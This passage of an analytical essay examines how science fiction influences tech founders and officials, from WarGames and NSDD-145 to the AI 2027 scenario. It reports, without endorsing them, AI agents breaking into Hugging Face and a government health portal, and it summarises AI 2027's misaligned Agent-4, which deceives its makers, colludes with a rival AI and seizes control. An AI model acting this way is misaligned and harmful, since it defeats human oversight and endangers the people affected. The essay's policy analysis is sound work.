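Some readers do mistake warnings for plans. Cory Doctorow's first novel is about the cruelty of a society run on reputation scores. He told the science magazine Nautilus that many readers had sent him well-meaning emails saying they were going to build the system. This is better evidence than most in this debate, because the readers stated their own intentions to someone who knew what the book meant. But they wanted to build a product, and nothing suggests that they ever held much power.

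The critics also disagree about what went wrong. Stross argues in the same essay that classic American science fiction was ideological from the start, and he traces its elitism and blind faith in technology to Hugo Gernsback, who founded the magazine *Amazing Stories* in 1926, and John W. Campbell, who edited its rival *Astounding* for more than thirty years. The economics blogger Noah Smith replied in Noahpinion's *In defense of science fiction* that this argument is almost the opposite of the Torment Nexus joke. The company in the joke misunderstands the author, whereas the billionaires in Stross's history understand Gernsback and Campbell perfectly well.

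Smith is right, and the difference matters because better reading might help if founders misread good warnings, but would only make things worse if they correctly absorbed a bad message.

Sam Freedman, a British policy writer, offers a third account. Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, quote him as saying that technology leaders see cyberpunk's settings as "prophetic visions of a world they need to try to escape". On this view, founders understand that a world run by megacorporations would be horrible, but they expect it anyway and so plan for Mars. Boucher and McAvan group Freedman with the critics who say technology leaders misread the fiction, but the leaders he describes have correctly understood these worlds as dystopias.

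It is also doubtful that cyberpunk is the fiction that shaped founders' politics. On a 2009 panel about changing the world, Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, was asked what people could build. He suggested starting from "the list of science fiction books from the '50s and '60s". The science writer Adam Becker, who reports the remark in a book excerpt (Becker (2025)), points out that Thiel's list ends before the cyberpunk authors began asking how the rich might use computers to concentrate power. The political scientist Henry Farrell agrees in *We need to escape the Gernsback Continuum* (Programmable Mutter) that outdated science fiction holds back Silicon Valley's imagination. Lepore, too, mentions Asimov and Robert Heinlein, not William Gibson. Founders do borrow from cyberpunk, but the clear cases are the truck, Walker's doorway and the metaverse.

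### What the founders said about power

Most of the quotations in this debate are about which books people like. Jeff Bezos called Banks "a huge personal favourite", and Mark Zuckerberg chose Banks's *The Player of Games* for his public book club in 2015. Sergey Brin of Google has named *Snow Crash*. None of the three was saying who ought to control anything, and only a handful of other remarks come closer to doing so.

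In June 2018, Elon Musk tweeted that he was "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks". He has also named SpaceX's landing vessels after Banks's starships and his family office after the novel *Excession*. Critics have found the tweet easy to attack, because nobody in the Culture, the society in Banks's novels, could be a billionaire, and if Musk took his politics from Banks, he did so very selectively.

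The literary scholars Boucher and McAvan argue that the novels are partly to blame. Besides the ruling Minds, the Culture has a secret service called Special Circumstances, which does terrible things for good ends. A reader could conclude that a wise elite may break the rules and that ordinary politics is obsolete. This argument is more careful than the charge of simple misreading, and it fits what critics have said about the Culture's hidden cruelties. But Boucher and McAvan's evidence that Musk drew this conclusion is thin. They infer from the name of his family office that he sees himself as an intellect beyond current morality, which is too much to infer from a name. They call the novels "ideological readymades", finished pictures of the future that founders can use to justify or describe what they are doing, but they don't claim that fiction determined anyone's conduct.

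Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has called Iain M. Banks's Culture "the best picture of a post-AGI future", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that matches people in every area. His remark is about where AI might lead and leaves open who should control it on the way there, which Banks never worked out either.

Sam Altman of OpenAI told the podcaster Joe Rogan that an AI president "makes a lot of sense" because it could talk to everyone on Earth and act on their collective preferences. The journalist Gal Beckerman, whose *Atlantic* article the literature blog summarises, connects this idea to Asimov's story "Franchise" (1955), in which a computer decides the American election. The resemblance is weak, because Asimov's computer works out the result by questioning a single voter, whereas Altman's AI would consult everybody. Altman doesn't mention Asimov in the quoted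 remarks, so the link is Beckerman's.

Thiel's record is the strongest. In his 2009 essay "The Education of a Libertarian," published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he wrote, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." He looked to cyberspace, outer space and the oceans as places beyond the reach of politics. The essay mentions Heinlein, but Thiel thought the libertarian future of classic science fiction would not arrive before the second half of this century. He also gave $500,000 to the seasteading movement, which wants to build self-governing cities at sea.

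Thiel linked Heinlein to a political aim in print and spent money on a related scheme, but it is still hard to say what the novels contributed. He mentions Heinlein while explaining why settling space will take too long to rely on, so the fiction illustrates a hope he could have had without it. At the end of the essay he puts his faith in a single person who builds "the machinery of freedom", the title of a 1973 book by the libertarian economist David Friedman, whose son Patri co-founded the Seasteading Institute.

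That points to libertarian theory as the main source, but the theory can't be fully separated from fiction. David Friedman dedicated his book partly to Heinlein, as one of the people he had learned from. Ideas from a novel may have entered libertarian thought a generation before Thiel wrote, and reached him through economists as well as through fiction itself.

### Three replies

The six authors *Nautilus* interviewed disagreed about how much power fiction has. Stross said that the whole AI boom came from taking science fiction too literally, and David Brin cited retired officers who credit works such as *Dr. Strangelove* with helping to prevent accidental war. N. K. Jemisin doubted that Musk, Bezos and Zuckerberg were influenced at all and thought they claimed to be because it made them "seem smart". Andy Weir said that fiction doesn't steer society and that writers are entertainers. Doctorow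 thought fiction did influence Silicon Valley but that the effect couldn't be measured, because many science fiction writers worked in technology themselves and the two fields influenced each other. Lois McMaster Bujold said that writers can't control how readers interpret a book.

Jemisin's suspicion that founders use novels as branding fits several cases. In January 2026 Musk told the US Secretary of War and Pentagon leaders, "We want to make Star Trek real, OK?" His audience buys rockets, and *Star Trek* makes for a friendly sales pitch. Farrell and Wang (2026) similarly write in *Does Silicon Valley Dream of Philip K. Dick?* that Silicon Valley likes to "dress its ambitions" in the science fiction of the 1950s.

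In Programmable Mutter's *What would Muskism be without Musk?*, Farrell notes that SpaceX's prospectus for investors defines "Kardashev II Civilization", a society that uses all the energy of its star. The term comes from a scale that the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in a 1964 scientific paper, though it could be mistaken for a phrase from a space opera.

Taşkale partly accepts the branding reply. He writes in *Aeon* that science fiction makes certain ambitions thinkable and certain seizures of power feel like common sense, but he doesn't mean that it "precedes or causes these projects". This is sensible, but hard to reconcile with his claim that Silicon Valley turned Gibson's warning into a product roadmap, because a roadmap guides what people do. His position also shifts the effect from the founders to their audience. If *Star Trek* makes a private space programme feel natural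 to voters and generals, it can matter even when the founder doesn't believe any of it.

Another reply is that millions of people have read the same books without wanting to escape from democracy. Stross and Doctorow know this literature well and oppose nearly everything Thiel stands for. Bill Gates's formative novel was Heinlein's *Stranger in a Strange Land*, which, according to Beckerman, he took as a warning against believing that technology is inevitable. Thiel, another billionaire who read Heinlein, drew different lessons.

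This shows that the books are not enough on their own, but they could still have an effect. Most smokers never get lung cancer, yet doctors know that smoking causes it because they compared the rates in smokers and non-smokers. Nobody has compared the politics of founders who grew up on Heinlein with those of founders who didn't.

The third reply is that something else explains the politics better. Lepore herself gives libertarianism a large role, pointing to "A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace", the 1996 manifesto in which John Perry Barlow told governments they had no authority online. Barlow used Gibson's word "cyberspace" but reversed the politics of *Neuromancer*. Companies dominate the network in the novel, while Barlow described a place where people would be free. According to a United States Studies Centre discussion of their book on Musk, Quinn Slobodian and Ben Tarnoff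 trace his worldview to video games, online trolling and apartheid South Africa's technological state, as well as science fiction.

Business interest may explain more than any of these. Oil companies and banks lobby against regulation without citing novels, and AI companies have the same reasons to do so. The theory that founders use fiction as a blueprint helps only when a founder wants an arrangement that the pursuit of profit alone wouldn't explain. Seasteading comes closest to that.

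### Telling influence from decoration

The most useful evidence of fiction's influence on a founder would date from before the founder had anything to sell. Letters and notebooks from a founder's teens, for example, would be much more convincing than an interview with the head of a public company. *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI* (Wiscomb, 2021), a doctoral thesis, shows how to look for such evidence. It uses Herbert Simon's papers at Carnegie Mellon University to trace how literature influenced the life and work of Simon, one of the founders of AI.

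Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public a private 2017 email in which two of his co-founders, arguing with him over who would control the company, wrote of avoiding an "AGI dictatorship". Many singularity stories describe the same fear, but the passage mentions no novel. Musk had publicly recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a work of philosophy, three years earlier, so a serious forecast is a more likely source than a film.

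A distinctive detail would also be some evidence of influence. Scholars can tell that one manuscript was copied from another when both contain the same odd mistake, and a company charter that reproduced a peculiar rule from a single novel would be similarly hard to explain by chance. Names like Excession are distinctive too, but they don't commit anyone to anything. A choice that required a sacrifice would be better evidence, such as a founder who cites Banks giving up ownership of an AI company because the Culture has no owners.

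Researchers could test the general claim by asking people who work in technology which novels they had read by the age of sixteen, what their parents' politics were, and who should control advanced AI. If 50% of Heinlein readers and 40% of non-readers opposed public control, the survey would need about 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the gap. But teenagers choose their own books, and a young libertarian may go looking for Heinlein. A school that assigned *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, his novel about a lunar revolution, in some years and not in others would allow a fairer comparison, because the pupils would not have chosen the book.

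## What officials and legislators take from fiction

Founders can borrow from a novel without telling anyone, but officials leave minutes, drafts and hearing records, so historians can sometimes date when a story influenced a decision. The best-documented case is *WarGames* (1983), a film in which a teenager looking for unreleased computer games dials into the US military's missile-command computer and starts a simulated nuclear war. The computer, an AI, can't tell the simulation from a real war and tries to launch the missiles.

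### Reagan's question

*WarGames* opened on 3 June 1983, and President Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David the next night. Lawrence Lasker, one of its two writers, arranged the screening. He says in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan* that the Reagans often came to his parents' dinner parties when he was a child.

The following Wednesday, Reagan met his national security advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss arms talks with the Soviet Union. Kaplan (2016), in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, reconstructs the meeting from interviews with participants and documents in the Reagan Library. Reagan retold the plot of *WarGames* at length and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later, Vessey told him the problem was "much worse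 than you think".

After fifteen months of memos and studies, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*, on 17 September 1984 (White House, 1984). It made the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, the "National Manager" for the security of government computers and telecommunications. The director could examine federal systems for weaknesses and had to approve all security standards and equipment. The directive cites threats from foreign intelligence services, terrorists and criminals as its justification and does not mention any film.

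### What was already under way

Vessey could answer within a week because specialists had worried about the problem for years. Willis Ware, who headed computer science at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advises the US military, had warned in 1967 that anyone with the right skills could break into a computer network. Vessey's staff passed Reagan's question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official, former NSA analyst and old friend of Ware's. Latham knew that the NSA had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications, and assumed that others could do the same to America.

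Ware had also helped with the film. Lasker and his co-writer, Walter Parkes, weren't sure that a teenager could plausibly reach a military computer by telephone, so they asked him. Ware had worked on the software for the real computer, and he told them that some officers left a line open so that they could work from home at weekends. The film that prompted the president's question had therefore drawn on advice from an expert in the same small circle as the one who received it.

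Kaplan's claim that Ware's warnings went unheeded for decades is too strong. President Carter signed a directive on protecting telecommunications in 1977, and the Defense Department set up a computer security centre in 1981. NSDD-145 replaced Carter's directive. According to a CIA officer's note on an early draft, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), a National Security Council staff member convened a working group to rewrite the 1977 text. The group first met on 29 August 1983, less than twelve weeks after Reagan's question, and the NSA brought a draft to that meeting. The officer warned that adding computers to the old policy "significantly changes the scope" and that the NSA's new role was controversial.

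The timing fits Kaplan's account, but the NSA also had its own reasons to want the directive. According to a later internal memo, quoted in *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a web page by the campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center, the agency "engineered" NSDD-145 through the Reagan administration. Most likely, the film got the president's attention and the NSA used that attention to advance its own plan.

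This is agenda setting, in which a story moves a problem up the list of things leaders deal with, while the solution comes from elsewhere. To show that this happened, a historian needs dated records of a leader ignoring the problem before the story and acting on it afterwards, and must then rule out other triggers. The dates for *WarGames* are unusually good, but other triggers are harder to exclude because a six-year-old policy that left out computers was due for revision anyway. A memo from that summer giving Reagan's question as the reason for the working group would nearly settle the question.

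### The film in Congress

New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) credits the film with leading to both the directive and the first federal anti-hacking law. Congress passed that law in 1984 and extended it in 1986 with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which is still in force. But members had been working on computer crime long before the film. The House Judiciary Committee held a hearing on the *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (House Judiciary Committee, 1984) on 23 September 1982, more than eight months before *WarGames* opened.

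A House science subcommittee under Dan Glickman showed a clip of *WarGames* during three days of hearings in September and October 1983, according to the subcommittee's report, *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (House Subcommittee on Transportation, Aviation and Materials, 1984). The first witness, 17-year-old Neal Patrick, belonged to the 414s, a group of Wisconsin hackers who had broken into computers at Los Alamos National Laboratory and a New York cancer hospital. He testified that members had created an account for themselves at Los Alamos and named it "Joshua", after the password in the film.

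By the autumn of 1983 legislators had a real break-in to consider as well as a fictional one, and nobody can cleanly separate the influence of the two. The film clip made the subject vivid, but the subcommittee did not adopt the film's view of the problem. Its report concluded that the greatest threat came from people with permission to use the systems, although the media kept focusing on hackers. Ware, one of the witnesses, gave the subcommittee the same advice about business computers.

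### Congress takes the power back

The directive's effect on who governed computers didn't last. Kaplan says it put the NSA in charge of securing every computer in the country, including business and personal ones. Its text is narrower, since the government would only encourage and advise private owners and help them where appropriate. Even so, it gave a secretive military agency authority over a great deal of civilian information. Officials used that authority, and in October 1986 they issued the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986). (MEL Magazine says that privacy concerns prevented the directive's policy committee from ever forming, but this document is number two in the committee's series.)

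Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat with a long record on civil liberties, led the opposition. Congress passed the *Computer Security Act of 1987* (U.S. Congress, 1988), which made the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian body, responsible for security standards on unclassified federal systems and left the NSA with only an advisory role. Reagan signed the act on 8 January 1988 and called it "a significant step forward" in his *Statement on Signing the Computer Security Act of 1987* (Reagan, 1988).

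*WarGames* comes closer than any other case to showing a full chain from story to outcome. The film, about a boy and a military computer, set off a dispute between two parts of the state and helped an intelligence agency gain control of civilian systems for about three years, a result that would have been hard to predict from the plot.

### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

Forty years later another president, Joe Biden, watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) at Camp David. In the film's opening minutes, a rogue AI called the Entity sinks a submarine and kills its crew. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, watched it with him and told the Associated Press that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about" (Boak and O'Brien, 2023, *Biden signing new AI order*).

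Reed's "if" matters because Biden was already concerned about AI. His cabinet and his science advisers had each discussed it at two meetings, and in June, before the film's release, he had told civil society advocates in San Francisco to take as long as they needed. The executive order he signed on 30 October 2023 required leading developers to share safety test results with the government and directed officials to work on labelling AI-generated content. None of these provisions resembles a response to the Entity, and Reed traced the labelling rules to fake images of Biden and his dog and to demonstrations of voice cloning.

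Reagan's question surprised his advisers and sent them to find an answer, whereas Biden's staff were already writing his order when he saw the film. The film may have strengthened his sense of urgency, but there is no sign that the order would have been different without it.

### Clancy and the comfort of being right

Daniel and Musgrave (2017), in *Synthetic experiences*, offer the most developed theory of how fiction affects officials. They argue that people process a story partly as if they had witnessed its events, and later draw on it much as they would on their own experience. These "synthetic experiences" can change a belief, strengthen one, or displace what someone learned from better sources. The theory applies to ministers as well as ordinary readers.

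One example is Tom Clancy, whose thrillers about submarines and spies were bestsellers in the 1980s. British government papers released in 2015 show that Reagan recommended *Red Storm Rising* to Margaret Thatcher in 1986 as a good picture of Soviet intentions. According to the military news site Task & Purpose, members of Congress also cited the novels, and Senator Dan Quayle used *Red Storm Rising* to argue for anti-satellite weapons.

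These episodes show that powerful people used the books, but Reagan had distrusted the Soviet Union for decades before Clancy published anything. *The good guys win*, a study of the two men, argues that his administration used the novels to build support for its security policy and that the novels reinforced his confidence in it, but that Reagan himself remained the driving force. This is justification after the fact, which differs from agenda setting in that the policy appears in documents before the story turns up in speeches and recommendations to friends.

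Clancy's *Debt of Honor* (1994) ends with a pilot flying an airliner into the US Capitol. Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism chief during the attacks of 11 September 2001, told the official commission on the attacks that he owed his awareness of aircraft as weapons more to Clancy's novels than to intelligence warnings. This is almost exactly what Daniel and Musgrave's theory predicts, and Clarke had no obvious reason to invent it. But the commission also found that the CIA's counterterrorism centre had never analysed how a hijacked plane might be used as a weapon, so Clarke's synthetic experience had not become government policy.

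Daniel and Musgrave present the Clancy material as showing that their theory is plausible, not as a test of it. Musgrave has since listed on his blog the idea that popular culture changes how people think about international relations among the "strong claims" that scholars use to justify articles on the subject.

Novelists can also influence policy outside their fiction. New America describes a council of science fiction writers and aerospace professionals that met at the writer Larry Niven's home soon after Reagan's election. Reagan used wording from its reports in the 1983 speech that launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, his plan to shoot down Soviet missiles from space. The council's chief organiser, Jerry Pournelle, wrote science fiction, but he influenced the speech with a policy paper, as a lobbyist might.

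### The Terminator as shorthand

Officials mention fiction most often as shorthand. *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI* (Reynolds, 2023) collects examples from the Pentagon. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum", the question of what happens when a machine that can kill also decides for itself. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, asked how America should respond "if our competitors go to Terminators". Reynolds calls such references "rhetorical repertoires".

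Selva and Work drew different lessons from the same films. Selva worried about handing a moral decision to a machine, and Work worried about falling behind China and Russia. Since the films can be used to support either side, they probably didn't decide either man's view. To show that such references matter, a researcher would have to find that audiences judge the same argument differently with and without them. Young and Carpenter tried something close to this in their survey on autonomous weapons, but any effect was too small to detect.

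For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Carpenter also interviewed members of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of organisations seeking a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and observed its events. In *Friday Nerd Blegging*, a blog post about the research, she reports that most of the science fiction framing came from journalists and independent bloggers, not from the organisations in the campaign. This weakens the accusation that campaigners were exploiting film images. She also noticed that jokes about science fiction worked as a social "lubricant", easing arguments among people who otherwise disagreed. Such joking may be the most common use of fiction in policy circles, and it doesn't necessarily change anyone's mind.

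The European Parliament has cited Isaac Asimov's robot stories in a formal resolution. In the stories, three laws built into every robot forbid it to harm people, require it to obey them and let it protect itself only when that doesn't conflict with the other two. The Parliament passed the resolution on 16 February 2017 by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. It asks the European Commission to propose civil law rules on robotics, and opens with Frankenstein's monster, the Golem of Prague and Karel Čapek's robots. A later recital states that Asimov's laws must apply to the designers, producers and operators of robots, because the laws "cannot be converted into machine code".

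The European Parliament's recital on Asimov's laws is better than its reputation. Asimov's laws bind robots, but the recital turns them into duties for the people who make and run robots, where ordinary product law already put responsibility. A more contentious paragraph asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", liable for damage they cause. Asimov's laws are a poor explanation for that idea, since they don't make robots liable for anything. In 2020 the Parliament declared legal personality for AI unnecessary.

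### Where the companies went

The officials in these cases learned from fiction to fear intruders, rogue machines and rival states, but they did not get the idea from it that companies will control AI. The danger in *WarGames* comes from a hacker and a military computer. In *Dead Reckoning* it comes from an AI that several governments want to seize, and in Clancy's novels it usually comes from a foreign power.

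Companies build the machines in two of the stories that officials cite most. In the *Terminator* films, the contractor Cyberdyne Systems builds Skynet for the military. In Asimov's stories, U.S. Robots and Mechanical Men makes nearly all the robots and builds the three laws into them. Selva and Work didn't mention Cyberdyne, and the European Parliament's resolution borrowed Asimov's laws but left out the company that enforced them. In another recital, the Parliament does warn that robotics could concentrate wealth and influence in the hands of a minority, but it bases that concern on growing divisions in society and cites no story.

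Reynolds argues that talk of Terminators hides the routine uses of AI in war, such as sorting data and choosing targets. He mentions Palantir's claim that its software informs targeting in Ukraine. A private company helping an army choose whom to shoot is much closer to cyberpunk than to Skynet, and an official who thinks about military AI through *The Terminator* may never ask about the company's contract.

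Fiction may offer officials few ideas about who controls AI. Ed Finn, who analysed recent AI stories with Hudson and Wylie, wrote in *Issues in Science and Technology* that the stories were also vague about who owned or controlled the AI. He describes research by Manjana Milkoreit, who found that experts at the UN climate talks had trouble picturing success, much as the Budapest students struggled to describe a good future with AI. Commissioned stories can fill some gaps. The legal scholar Ryan Calo, who wrote a response to one, said it showed him a connection in robotics law he had never thought of.

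The records are also biased toward cases where fiction prompted officials to act. A frightened official asks questions, which produce memos. An official persuaded by novels like *Snow Crash* that companies will win anyway is more likely to do nothing, which leaves no record. The lack of documented cases is therefore weaker evidence against this effect than it seems. Interviews asking legislators and their staff why they considered AI bills hopeless and dropped them would provide better evidence. If they cited lobbying or lost votes, fiction would explain little. Among the stories that officials have read, AI 2027, which reached Vice President JD Vance, comes closest to the subject because it is about a race between companies.

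### Does science fiction push officials towards pauses?

Some legal scholars argue the opposite, that fiction makes officials regulate too much. For decades, films have shown computers and robots disobeying, rebelling or trying to exterminate humanity, and research suggests that such stories make audiences see AI more negatively. On this view, the fear leads people to favour drastic measures such as an industry pause, a legal moratorium or a federal agency that licenses advanced AI. A moratorium may be hard to lift because people tend to prefer existing arrangements (status quo bias), and licensing may slow innovation and make a country less competitive. These scholars conclude that policymakers should correct for the influence of science fiction before they decide.

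These harms are possible, and the history of *WarGames* gives the general worry some support, since the film drew attention to outside hackers when insiders were the larger problem. But the argument depends on fiction having a strong effect on policy, and there is little evidence that it does. If decades of stories about killer robots had pushed governments towards pauses and licences, the United States should have some by now, yet in early December 2026 it had neither a federal moratorium nor a licensing law for advanced AI. Status quo bias may also make it just as hard for a country with no AI regulator to create one as for another country to abolish one.

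Officials and legislators can now base their concern about rogue AI, and their case for rules, on real incidents, so the argument's assumption that people could only have learned this concern from films is harder to believe than it was in 2023. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, August 2026). Another OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal in June, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026).

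At least one American proposal looks like a response to incidents of this kind. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes a draft, the SAFE AI Act, that would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. These provisions match the recent incidents much more closely than they match any film.

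Fiction can still affect which real incidents people notice, as it seems to have done with the 414s. An AI breaking into a computer is a more familiar story than a company quietly gaining control of a public service. Officials could check for this by listing the harms they know about, estimating the damage from each, and comparing the list with the subjects of their hearings.

### The government adopts "Super Intelligence"

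On 29 September 2026, the day he signed the White House Accord with AI companies, President Donald Trump issued an executive order telling federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the order covers all AI but leaves the legal definition unchanged. In official usage, the term now applies to a program that sorts tax forms as well as to the machine that I. J. Good imagined in 1965.

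The order shows that a word from the singularity tradition has become respectable enough for a government to adopt, but not that the government believes the story that came with it. Two weeks earlier, Trump had called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, September 2026). The government may also have picked up the word from somewhere other than fiction. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had made it common among technologists by 2014, and companies took it up as a selling point, as Meta did in 2025 when it named its AI division Superintelligence Labs.

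The change of name also gives no one new powers over AI, because it doesn't alter any legal duties. But it could make the subject harder to discuss. Members of Congress have introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning a future machine far beyond human ability. A voter who hears the government call every chatbot "Super Intelligence" might well think the bill would ban chatbots. Or people might get used to the phrase and stop noticing it. A pollster could find out by asking half of a sample about regulating "artificial intelligence" and the other half about regulating "Super Intelligence", much as Young and Carpenter tested the label "killer robots".

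## AI 2027, a scenario that reached the US vice president

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit that forecasts AI, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month account of how one company might build superintelligence by the end of 2027. JD Vance, the US vice president, had read it by the end of May. *AI 2027* is about a company and its government, whereas most of the stories that officials mention are about hackers, rogue machines or foreign enemies. The scenario has two endings, and a different party controls the AI in each.

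### Between a forecast and a story

*AI 2027* states in its foreword, "Our goal is predictive accuracy." Its authors extrapolated trends in computing power and test scores, collected comments from more than 100 people, and ran about 25 tabletop exercises in which players took the parts of companies and governments. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked on governance at OpenAI, and his 2021 forecast of the next five years had correctly predicted chip export controls and $100 million training runs. His co-author Eli Lifland said on the AI safety podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that they knew of no good scenario that played events all the way through. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the draft to make it more gripping.

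In jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, the journalist Jasmine Sun asked Kokotajlo about the charge that AI 2027 was "just sci-fi". He replied that most fiction writers want to entertain or to prove a point, whereas he had tried to guess what would happen. That is a real difference in intention, but some of the guesses have more support than others. AI 2027 draws on detailed models of computing power and of the speed of AI research, but has no comparable model of politics. Kokotajlo and his coauthors asked think tank staff and congressional aides what to expect and, since nobody knew, picked a best guess. In an early draft, California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, became law. After the governor vetoed it, they assumed there would be no meaningful regulation.

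The part of the scenario about who governs AI has the least research behind it. The hopeful ending is also more of a story than the grim one, because the authors reached the grim ending by following what seemed most plausible, then went back to the same starting point and looked for a route that left humans in charge.

### OpenBrain and the White House

In AI 2027, OpenBrain is an invented company that stands in for whichever real company leads in AI. It has about 20% of the world's AI computing power, and its American rivals are three to nine months behind. The US government starts out as a customer, when the Defense Department hires OpenBrain for cyber operations and research. In February 2027, OpenBrain shows officials a model that hacks almost as well as the best humans. The company wants to stay on good terms with the executive branch, "basically the only actor that can stop them now".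 In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too badly informed to stop the company.

Someone in the cabinet mentions nationalising OpenBrain. The president's advisers, who are technology executives, reply that this would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and the president only tightens the security rules. By July OpenBrain's rivals want regulation to slow it down, but the president is already on OpenBrain's side.

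In October a whistleblower leaks a memo warning that OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, may be working against its makers. The White House now fears the company as well as the model, because OpenBrain's aims might differ from the country's. It amends its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of executives and officials. It also considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive, but gives up after the company's staff protest.

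OpenBrain's contract is close to the reverse of the one in *RoboCop*, which puts a company in charge of the police. It gives the government a presence inside the company, though Congress can only send subpoenas. OpenBrain never runs a city or an army.

### Two endings

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the Oversight Committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, because the evidence against the model is inconclusive and DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor to serve Agent-4's interests. The successor becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials, then makes a deal with China's AI, which is also disloyal to its makers. In 2030 the AI that replaces them both kills almost everyone with biological weapons. The executives and officials had kept their titles, but by the end of 2027 they had lost any real chance of control.

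In the slowdown ending, the vote goes 6–4 the other way. Outside researchers catch Agent-4 lying, shut it down and build safer models whose reasoning people can read. The president uses the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the government powers over industry, to protect the American lead. He closes the AI projects of the five leading rivals and sells most of their computers to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. The heads of the rival companies cooperate in return for seats in the merged project.

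The superintelligence then answers to a committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. Committee members can read one another's conversations with the AI, so that none can use it to plot. When voters ask who controls the AIs, the vice president describes a group of experts. An opponent wants Congress in charge, and the vice president replies that Congress would be too slow. The vice president wins the 2028 election. Kokotajlo told Sun that the character is Vance.

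In an appendix on who rules the future, *AI 2027* argues that this arrangement can't last. Sooner or later the committee must hand its power to elected institutions or use the AI to subvert them, and the appendix treats both outcomes as possible. A split committee might let Congress in, since each side could leak the other's plans. But some members might fear that a wider circle would uncover their past crimes, and the AI could offer them a nearly riskless way to stay in power. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander calls the result "technofeudalism", although he expects the group to be too divided for a harsh dictatorship.

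### How it reached Vance

Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, says that more than a million people read the scenario in its first few weeks. Vance's remarks suggest that he found it through the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, who published a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, on 15 May 2025. Later that month, Vance said on the same podcast that he was worried and added, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on", according to a video transcript, Coconote's *AI 2027 Scenario Overview*.

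In The New York Times interview *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*, Douthat asked Vance whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because if America paused, China might carry on, and Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

Vance's record before and after May 2025 gives little sign that the scenario changed his policy. In February 2025, two months before the scenario was published, he told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". In July the administration called its AI plan *Winning the Race*. Vance's worry may have been new, and Kokotajlo noted that Vance also wanted the Pope to be more involved in the issue. But he could have formed both views from the news or talking to people in the industry. By July 2026, according to Axios' *First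 look*, the administration had "just" come around to AI safety, but more than a year of new models had by then given officials other reasons to change their minds.

The case shows that a scenario with no official backing can reach the vice president within weeks, and that he will mention it in public. This is evidence for the second of the five links, that audiences absorb the picture. It is weak evidence that his beliefs changed, and no evidence that he thought differently about who would control AI. When he discussed the pause, he talked about China, although far more of the scenario is about OpenBrain and the committee. A request from his office for a briefing on the concentration of power, dated soon after May 2025, would be much stronger evidence of influence.

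### A warning or a reason to race

Vance's doubt about a pause also prevails in the race ending, where China offers large concessions for a mutual halt and OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" The authors plainly meant the decision to continue as a mistake, since it leads to extinction, and they say they prefer the choice to slow down.

Readers who want to beat China can find support in the hopeful ending, though. America pauses for only a few months, seizes the advantage in computing power and follows a strategy the president calls "We win, they lose". By about 2030 most countries have joined a world government under obvious American control. An official could conclude from this that the best policy is a short safety check followed by a faster race. AI 2027 warns only in an appendix that this ending is not a recommendation.

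Critics also worried that readers might give up. Sun summarises an argument by Jessica Dai and Saffron Huang that the scenario hides how much people can still change and uses its authors' credentials to make doom look inevitable. Dai and Huang have a point about the legislature, which loses in both endings because the authors assumed it would be slow. But the plot depends on a committee vote that could go either way.

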